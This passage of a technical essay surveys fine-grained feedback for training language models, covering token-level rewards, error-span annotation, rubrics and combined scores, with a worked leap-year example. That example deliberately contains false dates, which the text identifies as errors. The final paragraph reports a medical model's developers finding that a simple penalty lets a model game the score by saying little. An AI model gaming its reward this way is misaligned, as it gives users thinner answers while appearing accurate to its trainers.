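The same model supplied the verdicts for the balanced rewards and both kinds of single reward, so the comparison mostly isolates how training uses those verdicts. Token rewards did better than single rewards, and they worked best when rewards for correct words balanced the penalties. Doubling the rewards for correct words lowered the product to 48.8, and halving them lowered it to 38.0. Every kind of training also made answers much less informative. For a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the product fell below its starting value on two of the three tests.

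Li and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors. That would favour human annotation, since translation annotators miss many errors but rarely mark correct text as wrong. But the test was uneven because supported tokens vastly outnumber wrong ones, so mislabelling 20% of the supported tokens introduces many more mistakes than missing 20% of the wrong ones.

The loss from penalising whole claims is more troubling, because people agree about sentences much better than about exact words. A person could mark the sentence, and a model could then pick out the words responsible. In a check of 90 answers, looking only at claims the marking model had correctly identified as false, 95% of the words it picked out were wrong, and it found 90% of the wrong words.

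Developers can also place a reward without marking anything. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, start from several programs that each check one thing, such as whether a database query runs and whether it returns the right result. For each check, the language model reads its own response twice, once with the information that the check relies on and once without. If a token's predicted probabilities change a lot, the method assumes that the token is relevant to the check. The weight of a token is then

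w = (1 − β) + β × (its relevance / the average relevance)

where β controls how strongly the reward follows relevance. With β at 0.5, a token four times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. In one query that used "greater than or equal to" where it needed "greater than", most of the penalty landed on the faulty comparison.

The weights average 1, so each response receives the same total reward as it would if the reward were spread evenly, and only the placement changes. On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Instruction following improved by 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another, though the 0.7-point gain is within the variation between training runs. This is cleaner evidence than most that location helps, but the benefit is small.

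### One answer judged in two ways

Suppose someone asks, "Why was 2000 a leap year when 1900 wasn't, and when did the rule begin?" Answer A reads:

> The Earth takes about 365.2422 days to go round the Sun, so a calendar with 365 days in every year drifts against the seasons. Julius Caesar's calendar added a day every fourth year, which was slightly too often. By the sixteenth century, spring was arriving about ten days too early. Pope Gregory XIII introduced a new rule in 1752. Years that divide by 100 are not leap years unless they also divide by 400. That is why 1900 had no 29 February but 2000 did. Leap years have fascinated people for centuries, and the history of the calendar is full of surprises. Britain adopted the new calendar immediately, and most of the world now uses it.

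Answer B is shorter:

> 1900 was not a leap year because most century years don't have a 29 February. The year 2000 was an exception. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the rule in 1582 because the older calendar had too many leap years.

Everything in B is true, but it never explains why 2000 was an exception. A explains it but gets the date wrong. Gregory introduced the rule in 1582, and Britain adopted it in 1752.

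An annotator who has to choose would probably pick A, since only A answers the main question. Training on that choice raises the reward for all of A, including the wrong date.

An MQM-like annotation might look like this:

| Answer | Marked span | Category | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1752 | Factual error | Major | 5 |
| A | immediately | Factual error | Major | 5 |
| A | The sentence about fascination and surprises | Irrelevant | Minor | 1 |
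| B | Whole answer | Missing information (the rule about 400) | Major | 5 |

The categories separate problems that need different checks. An annotator has to look up a date but can spot a needless sentence by reading. CH-Wang and colleagues offered a longer list of 19 reasons for disliking a passage, including that the annotator disagreed with it. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) also used a longer list, with ten error types for news-style paragraphs. A short list is probably enough for a reward, as it was for ranking translations.

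The spans in the table are as small as possible. Dou and colleagues point out that one can widen a narrow mark later but can't narrow a wide one. A developer can therefore collect marks on exact words and still train on whole sentences if annotators disagree about boundaries. Some tasks need larger units from the start. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes marks that each cover everything the agent did in response to one request. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) notes that most researchers have pursued ever denser rewards without asking which level of detail is meaningful and stable to train on.

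The table follows MQM in rating an error as major if it misleads the reader, so the claim about Britain is major even though the user didn't ask about it. If "major" applied only to things the user asked about, the scores would penalize a false side remark no more than a needless sentence, and training on them would do little to teach a model to check its side remarks.

The total is 11 for A and 5 for B, so the marks put the answers in the wrong order. The scheme could fix this by giving 25 points, as MQM does for a non-translation, to an answer that leaves the main question open. Or the annotator could set an overall score, as in ESA, say 65 for A and 40 for B, and treat the two false claims as one mistake, since both probably come from confusing Britain's date with Gregory's.

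Dividing the total penalty by answer length would be a bad way to compare long and short answers. Answer A has 116 words, and adding another 116 words of true, harmless text would halve its penalty per word.

To train on these marks, the developer can correct the two false claims in A and leave the rest unchanged. The original and corrected versions form a preference pair that differs only in those claims, so the reward model can't learn the preference from differences in length or tone.

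### When no source text settles the matter

In translation, annotators can settle most disagreements about what counts as an error by checking the source text. But an annotator checking an answer to the question about leap years can't learn from the question when Britain changed its calendar. Dou and colleagues therefore included a category for claims that a reader would have to look up. Annotators used this category most on text written by people, so marking a claim this way means only that nobody has checked it.

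The experiments on marked feedback described above largely avoid this difficulty. Wu and colleagues supplied passages, CH-Wang and colleagues supplied a document, and Li and colleagues checked claims against reference texts. All three tasks resemble translation in the most important respect, which is that the output can be checked against a text. The experiments therefore support collecting marks on answers based on documents, but they are much weaker evidence about answers from memory or advice on a career change.

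A developer can extend the favourable case somewhat by collecting reliable sources for each question once and giving them to everyone who judges an answer to it. This works for a question about leap years but not for a request to write a wedding speech.

Translation is also one of the few tasks with a profession from which to hire annotators. Dou and colleagues used crowd workers who had passed a paid training test. Most of what these workers marked was a real problem, but each worker missed most of the problems, so the researchers had ten workers annotate every paragraph. Each annotation cost $3.50, or $35 per paragraph.

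Longer outputs are one difference from translation that makes error marks more useful, because a preference between two long answers leaves more text unexplained than a preference between two sentences. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models that do well overall are significantly worse at judging long texts, and that an error's position affects models differently. Consistent with this, token rewards helped more on longer texts in the translation experiments. However, annotators need more time and attention for each long answer.

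### Faults that no span contains

Omissions are hard to mark even in translation, where the source shows what is missing. For open-ended answers, annotators have several imperfect options. They can mark the point where the missing text belongs, as in grammar correction. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) uses zero-length marks this way for missing words in learners' essays. A missing warning about side effects is harder to place than a missing word because it could go almost anywhere. Annotators can also mark the vague passage that needs more detail, as *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) does for lack of specificity. Or they can judge the completeness of the whole answer by comparing it with another, as Wu and colleagues did.

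Problems with tone and structure can be even harder to locate. Štulc and Drchal describe a set of 1,000 toxic online posts in which crowd workers had highlighted the toxic words. In 48.6% of the posts, no passage was highlighted by a majority of the workers. Some of them may have marked different words for the same reason, but many posts were apparently toxic in a way that no particular phrase explains. Similarly, when an essay's paragraphs are individually fine but in the wrong order, the problem isn't in any particular phrase.

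An answer can also perform the wrong task well. If someone asks how to word a resignation letter and receives an accurate account of employment law, there may be nothing to highlight. The user is best placed to notice this, and CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that users might highlight passages themselves to give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-down.

Finally, error marks don't record what makes one good answer better than another. Letting annotators highlight what they like could fix this, but they seldom do it. In CH-Wang and colleagues' data, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. People may notice faults more readily, or the answers, which came from an 8-billion-parameter model, may have contained little that annotators liked.

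### Written criteria and overall scores

Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a particular task or question, handle omissions better than marks do, as long as the rubric's writer anticipated them. A rubric for the leap-year question might give 5 points for stating the rule about 400, 3 for the correct date and 1 for staying on the subject. A gets 5 points and B gets 4, which is the right order. But A loses no points for the false claim about Britain, because nobody writing the rubric would have expected it. Marks can catch unexpected errors like this one, so it makes sense to use both.

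Gehrmann notes that Google's developers called rubric scoring an important part of training Gemini 2.5. He also warns that criteria need clear definitions, and that even researchers who study hallucination define it differently. Error categories also need clear definitions, so rubrics don't remove the need for careful guidelines. A rubric also doesn't show which words failed a criterion, but Zhai and colleagues' method could. They tested it on instructions with 5 to 13 separate requirements, each with its own reward.

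An overall score is the simplest way to capture qualities that nobody can list in advance. The closest parallel to ESA is the procedure in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, where professional writers edited 1,057 pieces of creative writing by language models. They highlighted weak passages, assigned each to one of seven categories, such as cliché or purple prose, and rewrote it. They then scored the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. The categories covered nearly everything the writers wanted to change, since they chose "other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits.

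The difference between the two scores estimates how much the marked problems mattered, which ESA doesn't do. If a text rises from 4 to 9 after editing, the marked problems were most of what was wrong with it. If it rises only to 5, its main weakness was probably something the writer couldn't fix passage by passage, such as a dull idea. The writers scored their own edits, so someone else should score at least a sample.

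A follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), chose between edited drafts using a model trained to score writing quality, and asked professional writers whether they agreed with the model's choices. It makes sense to use marks to guide the revision and an overall judgement to check whether it worked.

A developer who uses marks and an overall judgement in one reward also has to decide how to combine them. Suppose an answer to the leap-year question describes leap seconds instead, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0.1 for relevance. Averaging the scores gives 0.55, which is too high for a useless answer, while multiplying them gives 0.1. *Features as Rewards* (2026) multiplies the reward for correcting or retracting a false detail by scores for readability and staying on topic.

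*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, warns that simply subtracting a penalty for false claims encourages the model to game the score in long answers. Its developers increase the penalty as the answer does better on the medical task, so that the model can't do well just by saying little. But a poor answer then gets a smaller penalty for its false claims, which a patient may also believe.
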